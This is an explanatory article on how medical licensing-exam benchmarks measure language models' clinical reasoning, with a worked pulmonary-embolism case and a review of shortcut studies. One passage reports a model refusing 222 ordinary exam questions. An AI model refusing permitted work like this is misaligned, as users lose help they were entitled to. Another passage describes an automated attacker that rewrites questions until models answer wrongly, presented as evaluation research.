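# Medical exam benchmarks and clinical reasoning: how to test uncertainty and context-dependent decisions

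## What medical exam questions test and what clinical decisions require

Researchers usually measure the medical ability of a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) with multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. A set of these questions is called an exam benchmark, and the score is the share of correct answers. The best models now get about 95% of the most widely used set right. Clinical reasoning is a broader ability. A doctor collects information about a patient, works out what could explain it, and chooses what to do before the full answer is known. Researchers disagree about how much an exam score reveals about that ability.

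She is 58 and has a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that has lodged in the arteries of the lung. On an exam paper she might look like this:

> A 58-year-old woman comes to the emergency department with sudden shortness of breath and a sharp pain on the right side of her chest that worsens when she breathes in. She had a knee replacement three weeks ago. Her pulse is 112/min, her breathing rate is 24/min and her oxygen saturation is 91%. Her lungs are clear and her chest X-ray is normal. Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?
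>
> (A) Pneumonia (B) Pulmonary embolism (C) Pericarditis (D) Panic attack

The paragraph is a clinical vignette, a short description of a patient used as a test case. B is the correct answer, and the three wrong options are called distractors. The exam writer chose every detail. The operation raises the chance of a clot, the clear lungs and normal X-ray count against pneumonia, and the low oxygen counts against panic.

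The doctor on duty sees the same patient without a prepared summary or four options to choose from. She says she has been short of breath since yesterday, or perhaps the day before, and thinks she has caught her grandson's chest infection. She mentions her knee operation only when asked about surgery, and a stomach ulcer that bled two months ago only after another question. Her pulse is fast, but she has been rushing, and the X-ray shows a faint patch on the right that could be early pneumonia or nothing at all. After twenty minutes the doctor puts the chance of a clot at about one in five. A CT scan of the lung arteries would nearly settle the question, but the wait is three hours. The usual treatment is an anticoagulant, which keeps the clot from growing but makes bleeding elsewhere more likely. The doctor has to decide whether to give the first dose now or wait for the scan.

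### Where the exam questions come from

*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) reviews the 100 most cited papers on medical language models. In 60% of them, researchers tested models on public benchmarks made from medical exams, most often MedQA.

*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, a set of questions from real and mock licensing exams that were free to read online. It has parts from the United States, mainland China and Taiwan, but "MedQA" nearly always refers to the American part, which has 12,723 questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), including 1,273 in the test set. To stay within fair-use law, the team deleted one wrong option at random from each American question, leaving four options, so blind guessing earns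 25%. The questions average about 117 words.

A second benchmark, MedMCQA, is much larger and its questions are much shorter. Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, in *MedMCQA* (2022), collected 193,155 four-option questions from the two entrance exams that Indian medical graduates sit for specialist training, and from mock tests for them. The average question is about 13 words long, too short to describe a patient. A typical one asks which of four ultrasound findings most often accompanies a chromosome disorder. The questions cover 21 subjects. According to *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), dentistry supplies 1,203 of the 6,150 test questions, close to a fifth, while general medicine supplies 372.

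Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022) built MultiMedQA, the third benchmark that recurs in this literature, by combining MedQA and MedMCQA with five other sets in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*. Two of the five also have fixed answers. In PubMedQA, the model reads the abstract of a research paper and answers a question about it with yes, no or maybe. The other set is the medical subjects of MMLU, a general collection of four-option exam questions. The remaining three contain health questions from the public that need written answers, which the Google team had clinicians rate. The main scores that other researchers quote from MultiMedQA come almost entirely from the multiple-choice part.

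Accuracy on all of these benchmarks is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. A lucky guess gets full credit, and a dangerous error lowers the score by the same amount as a harmless one.

### How the scores rose and then stopped separating models

In 2020 the best system that Jin and colleagues tried scored 36.7% on the American test questions, and a keyword search through medical textbooks scored 36.1%. Large language models exceeded the usual human pass mark of 60% at the end of 2022. *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2024) reported 60.2% for OpenAI's Codex, using five worked examples and a vote over 100 sampled answers to each question, and the Google team reported 67.6% for Flan-PaLM in the same month. Five months later, *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal,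 Tu and colleagues, 2023) reported 86.5% for Google's Med-PaLM 2.

That is now history. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, ran fourteen models in September 2026 and set the results beside older ones. A selection from their figures:

| System | Year | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best specially trained system | 2022 | 50.3% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 86.1% | 73.7% |
| Med-PaLM 2 | 2023 | 86.5% | 72.3% |
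| Qwen 3.5 9B (small enough for a hospital to run itself) | 2026 | 91.9% | 74.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 94.4% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2026 | 94.7% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 2026 | 94.7% | 83.8% |
| Human pass mark | | 60% | 50% |
| Human expert | | 87% | 90% |

Pal and colleagues give 90% as the average mark of the top candidates in the Indian exams, so "expert" in the human rows most likely means a very successful exam-taker, not a panel of specialists who answered the same questions as the models. Jin and colleagues gave no human score for MedQA, explaining that the best students get nearly full marks and the worst fail.

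The differences between the top MedQA scores are now within noise. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, the four leading models have overlapping 95% confidence intervals on every benchmark. All twelve models in their main comparison answered the same 47% of the questions correctly, so those questions don't help distinguish the models. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, measured 96.0% for GPT-5 and 95.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 on MedQA, a gap of about 13 questions out of 1,273. The best score has also stayed the same. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025), a review of 39 medical benchmarks, already records 96% for OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from September 2024.

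A single accuracy figure also doesn't distinguish wrong answers from refusals. When Okonkwo and colleagues tested four models on MedQA, Claude Fable 5 refused to answer 222 questions, mostly basic-science ones. It scored 79.7% when refusals counted as errors, the lowest of the four, and 96.6% on the questions it did answer, the highest. It answered only 36 questions incorrectly.

Models still have room to improve on exam-style questions. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models of all sizes on 30 medical benchmarks. The average score was 78% on MedQA and about 24% on MedXpertQA, a set of specialist-level questions. Okonkwo and colleagues found clear gaps between strong models on MedXpertQA, where Claude Opus 4.8 scored 52.7%, GPT-5 scored 54.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 66.1% on the questions it answered. MedQA can no longer rank the best models, but it can still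 show that a model falls short. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scores 67.5% on it.

### The case for exam questions

Clinical work requires factual knowledge, and exam questions test a lot of it quickly. A doctor who does not know that surgery raises the risk of clots will not consider one when a woman with a new knee replacement walks in. Exam questions are also cheap to run. Nananukul and Kejriwal spent $60.60 in total to test twelve models on 3,076 questions in multiple-choice format. Because the answer key is fixed, scoring does not depend on a grader's opinion, and two laboratories that run the same model on the same questions should get nearly the same score. Doctors also already know what passing means for a person.

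Critics often describe the exam benchmarks as tests of recall. Warner and colleagues write that MultiMedQA has mostly saturated because it mainly consists of basic questions on medical knowledge. That description fits MedMCQA better than MedQA. Jin and colleagues sorted 100 randomly chosen American questions from MedQA by hand and found that 98 described a patient and then asked for a diagnosis, treatment, examination or mechanism, while two asked for a single fact. In the mainland Chinese part, 75 in 100 questions asked for a single fact.

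One of their examples takes several steps to answer. A 57-year-old man has had weakness in his right arm and leg for two months. The forearm is wasted and its reflexes are weak, while the leg is stiff, with an abnormal reflex in the foot. Some relatives have had "musculoskeletal problems". The options are two immune-system markers, two gene mutations and a viral infection, so the diagnosis itself is not among them. The test-taker has to recognize that wasting in one limb and stiffness in another suggest amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease of the nerve cells that control movement, then take the relatives' problems as a hint that the disease is inherited, and then know which gene causes the inherited form. The keyword search of 2020 failed on such questions because it retrieved passages that matched one symptom at a time. In 68 of 100 sampled questions, none of the top 25 passages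 contained any useful evidence.

There is some direct evidence that models that answer correctly do some of the reasoning a question requires. A physician on the team of Liévin and colleagues read 50 explanations that InstructGPT, a 2022 model, had written for USMLE questions. Of the 16 that ended in the right answer, 15 contained a correct step of reasoning and 14 a correct piece of recalled knowledge. Of the 34 that ended in a wrong answer, 29 contained a reasoning error. Right answers and sound reasoning mostly went together, but the sample is small, only one physician read the explanations, and the model is long out of date. Four of the 16 right answers also came with wrong or missing knowledge, so a correct answer is decent evidence of sound reasoning but doesn't guarantee it. Nananukul and Kejriwal also found that accuracy drops sharply when models have to answer without seeing the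 options.

### What the doctor has to do

For the woman in the emergency department, most of the doctor's work is gathering the findings, which happens before the point where an exam question starts. Her knee operation and ulcer came out only because somebody asked, and each further question or test takes time away from other patients. In a vignette, the question writer has already selected the findings that matter and included few others.

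A doctor keeps a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain the findings, usually in order of likelihood or danger. For one patient, the list might be chest infection, strained muscle, clot in the lung and heart attack. The clot is not the most likely of these, but the doctor keeps it on the list and considers it early because it can kill within hours. In the exam question, the test-taker picks one diagnosis from a list of four already provided.

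The doctor's list of possible diagnoses then changes as results come in. A raised temperature would make infection more likely, and a swollen calf would make a clot more likely. Finally the doctor acts or decides to wait, and either choice has consequences. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes multiple-choice benchmarks because they tend to test a single moment, while clinical work goes through many steps and returns to earlier ones. It also points out that real patients often have equivocal findings, so a test made only of textbook presentations leaves out part of the job.

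Two of these steps, changing the list and deciding whether to act, have a simple mathematical form.

### How a finding changes a probability

The probability of a condition before a new finding is the pre-test probability, and the probability after it is the post-test probability. The finding's likelihood ratio connects the two. It is how often the finding occurs in people who have the condition, divided by how often it occurs in people who do not. A ratio above 1 makes the condition more likely, and one below 1 makes it less likely.

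The calculation is easiest in odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), and Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then becomes one multiplication:

post-test odds = pre-test odds × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't describe a real test. The doctor starts at a probability of 20%, which is odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If a scan comes back positive, with a likelihood ratio of 8, the new odds are 0.25 × 8 = 2, a probability of 2/3, or about 67%. If the scan is negative, with a likelihood ratio of 0.1, the new odds are 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025, a probability of about 2.4%.

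Even the positive result leaves a one-in-three chance that there is no clot. In a healthy 25-year-old with a pre-test probability of 2%, the same positive scan raises the probability of a clot only to about 14%. A doctor who has learned that "a positive scan means a clot" will be wrong about most such patients who have a positive scan.

One can multiply the likelihood ratios for several findings only if the findings are independent of each other, both among people with the condition and among people without it. Fast breathing and low oxygen, for example, tend to occur together whatever the cause, so multiplying by the full ratio for each counts much of the same evidence twice and leads to overconfidence.

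### When a probability is high enough to act on

A probability does not settle what to do. The doctor also needs to know how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let B be the net benefit of treating a patient who has the clot, and H the harm of treating one who does not, both in the same units. If the probability of a clot is p, treatment brings an expected gain of p × B and an expected loss of (1 − p) × H. It is worth giving when the gain is larger, which works out to

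p > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which treating is better than not treating. The American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer described this approach in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975. The units drop out, so only the ratio of harm to benefit matters. McKinney and colleagues describe decision curve analysis, a method for evaluating prediction models that is based on the same idea. It calculates how much good a model does at each threshold a doctor might use.

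Suppose the harm is 1 and the benefit is 9 for a patient with no special risk of bleeding. The threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 10%, so a doctor who thinks a clot is 20% likely should start the anticoagulant now. But the woman in the example had a bleeding ulcer two months ago. If that raises the harm to 6 and leaves the benefit at 9, the threshold becomes 6/(6 + 9) = 40%, and at 20% the doctor should wait for the scan before starting the drug.

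| What the doctor knows | Probability of a clot | No special bleeding risk (threshold 10%) | Recent bleeding ulcer (threshold 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative scan (ratio 0.1) | 2.4% | Do not treat | Do not treat |
| Before any scan | 20% | Treat | Wait |
| Weak evidence for a clot (ratio 2) | 33% | Treat | Wait |
| Positive scan (ratio 8) | 67% | Treat | Treat |

The two patients have the same chance of a clot in every row, but the right decision differs in the middle two rows. Diagnostic skill alone would not reveal this. If anything, the example understates the difference, because it holds the benefit of treatment constant. Anticoagulants also cause bleeding in people who have clots, so the ulcer should lower the net benefit of treating them. If that benefit falls from 9 to 4, the same five units by which the harm rose, the threshold rises to 60%.

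In 1980, Pauker and Kassirer extended this reasoning to when a test is worth doing. A result is useful only if it could move the patient across the threshold. With the ratios above and a threshold of 10%, the scan can change the decision only if the patient's starting probability is between about 1.4% and 53%. Below that range, even a positive result leaves the patient under the threshold, and above it, even a negative result leaves the patient over the threshold. The radiation, expense and delay of a real scan narrow the range further. At 20%, the woman is well inside it whichever threshold applies to her, so the scan should go ahead. The remaining decision is what to do during the three hours before it.

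Exam writers can put such a decision into a question, and some USMLE questions do ask for the next step. To make the question fair, they have to mention the ulcer, the queue and enough about the odds to make one option clearly best. The candidate then doesn't have to find out about the ulcer or notice that it matters more than the grandson's cough.

### What a score is supposed to measure

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea in 1955 for traits such as intelligence or depression, which cannot be measured directly the way temperature can.

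Alaa and colleagues apply it to medical benchmarks. The USMLE is meant to check that candidates have the baseline knowledge they need before practising medicine, and its designers refined it over decades by watching how human candidates performed. A person who passes has usually also spent years on hospital wards under supervision, so the exam can leave out much of what those years teach. Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that the score serves the same purpose for a language model. A MedQA score of 95% is strong support for the claim that a model knows a large body of medicine and can apply it to a tidy description of a patient. It is weaker support for the claim that the model reasons like a clinician, because the benchmark tests naming a condition from complete evidence and leaves the questioning of the patient, the one-in-five estimate and the choice about the anticoagulant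 almost untested.

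## How a model can pick the right option without working through the case

A model can arrive at "pulmonary embolism" in the clot question in at least four ways that don't involve reasoning from the woman's findings. Researchers look for each one by changing the question in a way that should make no difference to someone who worked through the case. If the model's score falls, they conclude that it had been using the shortcut. It is harder to show that the change really makes no difference to a careful reader, and most of the studies don't test this.

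| Shortcut | How it works on the clot question | Change that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered question | The model met the vignette in training, along with its answer | Shuffle the options, reword the question, or use an exam written after training |
| Cues in the options | Something about the four options marks one as the likely answer | Delete the vignette and show only the options, or swap the distractors |
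| Elimination | Three options look wrong, so the fourth must be right | Add distractors, drop the promise that exactly one option is right, or replace the right option with "none of the other answers" |
| Familiar word pairing | "Knee replacement" and "short of breath" often appear near "embolism" | Keep the familiar words and add a fact that rules out the usual answer |

### Remembered questions

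Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the web, so a model's training data may well include an exam question and its answer.

A simple check is to shuffle the options. A model that has only linked the clot vignette to the letter B will still answer B after "pulmonary embolism" has moved to D. In *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025) reordered the options in questions that their eight models had already answered correctly. The large models mostly stayed right, but the small ones often did not. The small models held up better when the team instead reworded the questions to ask for a true or a false statement. Wen and colleagues conclude that the small models had the knowledge but repeated a memorized answer whenever the question looked familiar enough.

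Shuffling the options is an imprecise test of memorization, though. It catches a model that remembers the answer's letter but misses one that remembers the words "pulmonary embolism". It also catches a model that prefers certain positions in the list, which has nothing to do with memory. Warner and colleagues ran most of their multiple-choice benchmarks three times, twice with shuffled options. On one set of 100 questions, Grok 4's best and worst runs differed by 11 points, compared with 2 points when the order stayed the same. For GPT-5.1, the gaps were 5 and 3 points, which is hardly a difference.

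Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) tested for memorization more directly in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*. They took questions from the Polish final exams for medical and dental graduates and asked six models to pick the original wording from among altered copies. If the models had memorized the exams, they should have done better on those from 2015 and 2020 than on the 2026 exam, which appeared too late to be in the training data. The models did about as well on the 2026 exam, so they were probably not relying on memory of the exams. The researchers also searched the web for 194 questions from a 2023 paper. They found the question in 169 cases but the right answer in only 36, partly because many of the pages belonged to paid revision sites that hide the answers.

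Models are more likely to have memorized MedQA, because anyone can download its questions and answers. Memorization probably explains part of small models' scores on it. The evidence is weaker for large models, and nobody outside the companies that build them can inspect the training data to check.

### Cues in the options

A model can sometimes pick the right answer from the options alone. Researchers test for this by deleting the question and showing the model only the options. In *PersianMedQA* (2025), a study of Persian medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose correctly 35.6% of the time this way, compared with 25% for random guessing. It did best in medical ethics, at 46.8%. An ethics option that mentions informed consent is usually right, and one that proposes withholding information from the patient is usually wrong.

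Ten points above chance is a real effect, but it comes nowhere near explaining a score of 95%. Some of it may not be cheating. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) sorts the written reasoning of models that saw only the options into five strategies. One relied on shallow cues, and it accompanied wrong answers more often than right ones. In the other four, the models recalled relevant facts, compared the properties of the options, spotted an inaccurate option, or guessed the missing question and then answered it. Someone who saw only the options pneumonia, pulmonary embolism, pericarditis and panic attack could use medical knowledge to infer that the question concerned chest pain or breathlessness, without reading about a patient.

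The effect is larger in questions with pictures. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 as "Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications", tested models on selected *New England Journal of Medicine* cases that nobody should be able to answer without the image. With the image removed, GPT-5 scored 37.7%, compared with 66.3% with the image and 20% for random guessing among the five options. GPT-4o got the lowest score, 3.4%, because it mostly declined to answer, which was the sensible response.

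The researchers then replaced the distractors one at a time with other plausible options, always leaving the right answer on the list. GPT-5's scores were:

| Distractors replaced | Without the image | With the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| 1 | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| 3 | 24.3% | 86.3% |
| All 4 | 20.0% | 90.9% |

This is fairly good evidence that memory doesn't explain GPT-5's advantage without the image. A model that remembered the right answer would still find it on the list after all four distractors had changed, but GPT-5 without the image fell exactly to chance. Its advantage must have come from the original set of options and how they related to each other. The scores in the right-hand column rose presumably because the journal's own distractors look a lot like the right answer on the image, while the substitutes were easier to rule out by looking.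 Replacing the distractors therefore changed the difficulty of the question as well as the cues, so neither column measures only one thing.

### Elimination

Ruling out conditions on a differential diagnosis is a large part of a doctor's job. Elimination is more powerful on an exam because the list of options is short and certain to contain the answer, so a candidate who can reject three of four options can pick the last one without any positive reason for choosing it.

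Some question formats make it very easy to pick the right option without working through the case. One question in the Polish exams offers three statements about the complications of chemotherapy and asks which are true. The options are "1 and 2", "all of the above", "1 and 3", "2 only" and "3 only". A candidate who knows that statement 3 is false can cross out three options at once. Both remaining options include statement 2, so the candidate only has to judge statement 1. Lasik and colleagues removed the combined options and asked models to list the true statements, counting only an exact match. Qwen3.5-122B, the strongest of the 21 models they tested, dropped from 84.0% to 62.8% on such questions in the medical final. Part of that drop is due to stricter marking, since three statements allow seven possible answers where the exam had five.

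Warner and colleagues compared two versions of the MedBullets question set, one with four options per question and one with an added wrong option. The extra option should not affect a model that is sure of its answer. Small models lost the most accuracy, large ones lost less, and Grok 4 lost more than its peers. A model that guesses would lose a little accuracy anyway, because the chance of a lucky guess falls from 25% to 20%.

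Elimination also depends on knowing that exactly one option is right. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) told 16 models that more than one option could be correct. The median MedQA score fell from 86% to 80%. Llama 4 Scout and two of Google's open models lost more than 35%. Four models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, stayed above 90%, so the strongest models gained very little from knowing that only one option was right.

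A model can also pick the right option while rejecting a wrong one for a false reason. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), researchers asked open models to give a reason for each option on 108 questions from Spain's residency entrance exam. The models did this in some of their correct answers, and they were no less confident in those than in correct answers with sound reasons for every option.

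### Taking the right answer away

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made a more drastic change to a sample of 100 MedQA questions, replacing the right option in each with "None of the other answers". In the clot question, the options would then be pneumonia, none of the other answers, pericarditis and panic attack. Remembering the words "pulmonary embolism" would no longer help, and the model would have to reject all three diagnoses on their merits. A clinician checked the altered questions, and the team kept the 68 in which "none" was now correct. Six models, prompted to reason step by step, answered both versions of each.

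| Model | Original questions | "None" as the right answer | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

(The running text of the paper gives different drops for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o, but only the figures in its table match the scores.)

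DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini are reasoning models, trained to work through intermediate steps before answering. They lost 12.5 points on average, while the other four models lost 33.8. All six got the same prompt to reason step by step, so training in reasoning seems to have helped in a way that the prompt did not.

The samples are small, and DeepSeek-R1's drop is only six questions. Bedi and colleagues report it as statistically significant on McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that a model got right in one version and wrong in the other. On the exact form of that test, a net loss of six is significant only if no question went from wrong to right. The bounds of their confidence intervals are also oddly all multiples of 1/74, as if the team had calculated them on an earlier set of 74 questions. These problems matter little for Llama 3.3, which lost 26 questions out of 68.

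Bedi and colleagues argue that the original and altered questions require the same clinical reasoning, so a model that really reasons should keep its score. That claim is too strong, because MedQA questions usually ask the candidate to compare options and choose the most likely diagnosis or the best next step. When "none" replaces the right answer, the candidate also has to judge whether the best remaining option is good enough. For example, if the right answer was "start an anticoagulant now" and a distractor was "order a CT scan", a sensible doctor might choose the scan once the anticoagulant was gone. The clinician who reviewed the questions removed nearly a third of the sample, presumably including questions of this kind, but the 68 that remained were checked by only one person. No doctors sat the altered test, so nobody knows how many points they would have lost.

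Another problem with the design is that "none" is the right answer to every altered question, so a program that always picked it would score 100%. When Lasik and colleagues made the same replacement in the Polish exams, a small medical model called MediPhi improved from 33.5% to 61.0% on the medical final. They traced the improvement to a habit of choosing "none". Llama 3.3 70B fell from 82.6% to 14.1% on the English version of the same exam. Random guessing among five options would score 20%, and a score that far below chance means the model was avoiding "none". A fair test would include questions where "none" is listed but wrong, so that a model couldn't score well by always choosing or always avoiding it.

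A model can also choose "none" correctly by accident. If a mistake leads it to an answer that isn't on the list, "none" is the natural choice. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) describes this pattern outside medicine. Among GPT-4o's multiple-choice responses that contained an error somewhere, about 11% had wrong steps followed by a correct choice of "something else".

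The six models Bedi tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so they don't show whether newer models have the same weakness. Lasik and colleagues tested one strong open model from 2026, Qwen3.5-122B, and its score on the English version of the medical final fell from 89.0% to 57.0%. That drop looks as bad as the older ones, but the test conditions were harsher. The models had to reply with only an option, which left no room for written steps. The team also selected questions with text-matching rules, and no clinician removed those where another option had become defensible. Llama 3.3 scored 42.6% under Bedi's conditions and 14.1% under these. The exams also differed, but the method probably explains a good part of that gap, and it probably lowered Qwen's score too.

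Extra reasoning does not fully solve the problem either. When Warner and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's open models, scores improved on all but two benchmarks in their suite, and one of the exceptions was a set built around "none of the above". Wen and colleagues found that all eight of their models, including o1, often still chose a listed option when no right answer was left. Most kept fewer than 40% of their answers right when the instructions allowed "none" but the list did not include it.

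### Familiar word pairings

Matching familiar details to the usual diagnosis is the hardest shortcut to tell apart from expertise, because good doctors do it all the time. A doctor who hears "knee replacement" and "short of breath" thinks of a clot before estimating any probabilities. The habit fails when the familiar words are present but the usual conclusion is false. Psychologists call this fixation on a method that has worked before the *Einstellung* effect.

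Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote 100 questions to provoke it. Their benchmark, mARC-QA, uses three devices:

- Some questions pair a familiar cue with a fact that makes the usual answer impossible.
- Some leave out a piece of information that a doctor would need, and the right answer is to ask for it. An option to seek more information appears in 53 of the 100 questions.
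- Some give a laboratory value near a well-known cutoff, for a patient to whom the cutoff does not apply.

The questions need only knowledge that medical schools teach early. The team kept a question if at least two of three physicians thought a new medical graduate could reasonably answer it.

The paper's main example is a patient who has no brain and takes an anticoagulant. Anticoagulants can cause brain bleeds, medical texts often mention the two together, and a brain bleed is one of the answer options. But a patient without a brain can't have a brain bleed. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the pre-test odds are 0 and stay 0 when multiplied by any likelihood ratio, so no symptom or test result can make a bleed possible. In one such question, the patient is also lethargic and has an abnormal EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. GPT-4o took the abnormal EEG as a sign of a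 possible bleed, but this patient could never have had a normal one, so the result isn't evidence of anything new. The right answer was to ask for more history, since the lethargy might have been there for years.

A doctor could reasonably worry about a bleed in this example, because a living patient must have at least a brainstem, and blood can also collect inside the skull from vessels outside the brain. Other questions have clearer answers. One involves a doubtful blood pressure reading from an amputated limb, and o1 recommended measuring it again on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist. In another, GPT-4o missed that the right first step with a patient who seems unconscious is to try to wake them.

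Five physicians took the test online with a two-hour limit and averaged 66%. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%, averaged over 15 runs each. They were overconfident in their answers. Several weaker models scored near or below chance, and some models specially trained on medical text got almost nothing right.

Physicians scored only 66% on questions meant to be easy, so some of the questions may be flawed. Kim and colleagues examined the 20 items that most of the physicians got wrong and found that DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine and consistently wrong on eight. They argue that ambiguous questions would have produced inconsistent answers, so the model's consistency is evidence against flaws in the benchmark. This argument works for ambiguity but not for errors in the answer key, because a wrong key would also cause both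 the model and most physicians to be marked wrong, as they were on those eight items. The team reviewed the eight and found no systematic fault, which is some reassurance, though the reviewers had written the questions themselves.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 51% on the questions physicians found hard and 52% overall, so doctors and the model seem to fail for different reasons. Kim and colleagues report that on the nine questions where the model beat the doctors, it kept to the constraints in the question and most of the doctors didn't, so the doctors fell for the trap too, but on different questions from the model.

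Warner and colleagues have since tested newer models on mARC-QA as part of their 2026 suite. The 61 models averaged 36.8%, less than half their average on MedQA. Some are very small, so the average is a poor guide to the best models, but it shows that mARC-QA remains much harder than an ordinary exam for models in general.

The *Nature Medicine* study applied the same idea to images. It kept each case's text and answer options but replaced the image with one that supported a distractor. A model that relied on the image should have switched to that option. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. These results are hard to interpret because the unchanged text may still have favoured the original diagnosis. A radiologist whose patient's scan contradicted their history might also suspect a file mix-up.

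### From a lower score to a claim about reasoning

Pan and colleagues took MedQA questions that each model had answered correctly and used an automated attacker to alter them. The attacker could negate an answer, ask which option is *not* the right treatment, add distractors or irrelevant details, plant a misleading hint, or insert a physically impossible measurement. It had access to the model's replies and could try again for up to five rounds. By the end, 94% of the correct answers had become wrong. Even for o4-mini, the most resilient model, 69% of its correct answers became wrong.

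That figure measures how often a persistent opponent can find some way to cause an error, which is useful to know about a system that strangers will use. It isn't an estimate of how often the model would be wrong about a reworded question. Starting only from correct answers also pushes the result downward. Imagine a model that knows 80 answers in 100 and guesses the other 20 among four options. It gets about 85 right, five of them by luck. If someone asks those 85 questions again, it will lose about four, with no change to the questions at all. The effect is much too small to produce 94%, but it is about half the size of DeepSeek-R1's drop in the Bedi study. (Bedi and colleagues avoided it by keeping questions whether or not the models had got them right.)

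The larger gap in the evidence is the lack of comparison with doctors. Of the experiments that change the question, only mARC-QA has a physician baseline, and it consists of five people. Wen and colleagues expect humans to do well on their altered questions, reasoning that people forget facts but consistently apply the ones they remember. They did not test this, and they concede that adding "none of the above" next to a right answer would probably confuse people because of their exam habits.

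A lower score on altered questions doesn't by itself show that a model isn't reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 still got 84% of Bedi's altered questions right, which is hard to explain as pattern matching when the original answer was no longer there. The results do support the weaker claim that part of an exam score depends on the format of the questions, and that this part is larger for small models and for models not trained to reason. To find out how much larger it is than it would be for a person, someone would have to give doctors both versions of the same questions. If doctors also lost nine points on Bedi's 68 questions, DeepSeek-R1's drop would be no evidence against its reasoning, but if they lost none, even that small drop would be.

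## Asking for a list of possible diagnoses

A test can ask the model to write the differential diagnosis itself. The model then has no answer options to compare or eliminate, and it has to answer at an earlier stage of diagnosis, when the findings still fit several conditions.

### What the list is for

The trial protocol *Effects of a computerised diagnostic decision support tool on diagnostic quality* summarizes research showing that misdiagnosis was most common when the doctor had never considered the correct diagnosis, and that doctors without the right hypothesis tended to explain away findings that didn't fit. For example, a doctor who hasn't thought of a clot may attribute the breathless woman's fast pulse to infection and not order the CT scan.

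A final diagnosis comes after the doctor has chosen which tests to order. Once a scan shows a clot, naming the condition takes little judgement, so a model could name it every time and still be poor at choosing which scan to order.

A good list is also selective. A list of forty conditions would almost certainly include the right one but would be useless to a doctor with twenty minutes. In *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors*, an evaluation of an automated system from the company Babylon, three doctors rated each list from poor to excellent. A list could lose marks for omitting an important condition or for including one unrelated to the symptoms.

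### How graders score a list

Suppose a model reads the woman's triage notes and returns, in this order, chest infection, pulmonary embolism, heart attack, strained muscle and pericarditis. She turns out to have a pulmonary embolism. A panel of doctors thinks all five conditions belonged on the list, along with a sixth, a tear in the aorta. The usual methods score this list very differently:

| Method | What the grader checks | Result |
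|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | Is the first diagnosis the right one? | Wrong |
| Top-5 accuracy | Is the right one among the first five? | Right |
| Bond score | How close does any entry come to the right one? | 5 out of 5 |
| Cannot-miss share | How many of the dangerous conditions are there? | 2 of 3 |
| All-or-nothing | Does the list match the panel's exactly? | 0 |

The Bond score comes from a 2012 evaluation of computer programs that generate differential diagnoses. Chan, Xu and Lv (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 are comparable in a complex diagnostic challenge*, set out its levels:

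- 5: the list contains the actual diagnosis.
- 4: it contains something very close, but not exact.
- 3: it contains something closely related that might have helped.
- 2: it contains something related that probably would not have helped.
- 0: nothing on it is close.

The scale has no score of 1, but some researchers use 1 for the bottom level, so averages from different studies are not quite comparable. Most researchers count a 4 or a 5 as a success. Graders can disagree about whether a diagnosis is "very close" or only "closely related". For the woman with a clot in her lung, one grader might give "clot in the leg" a 4 and another a 3.

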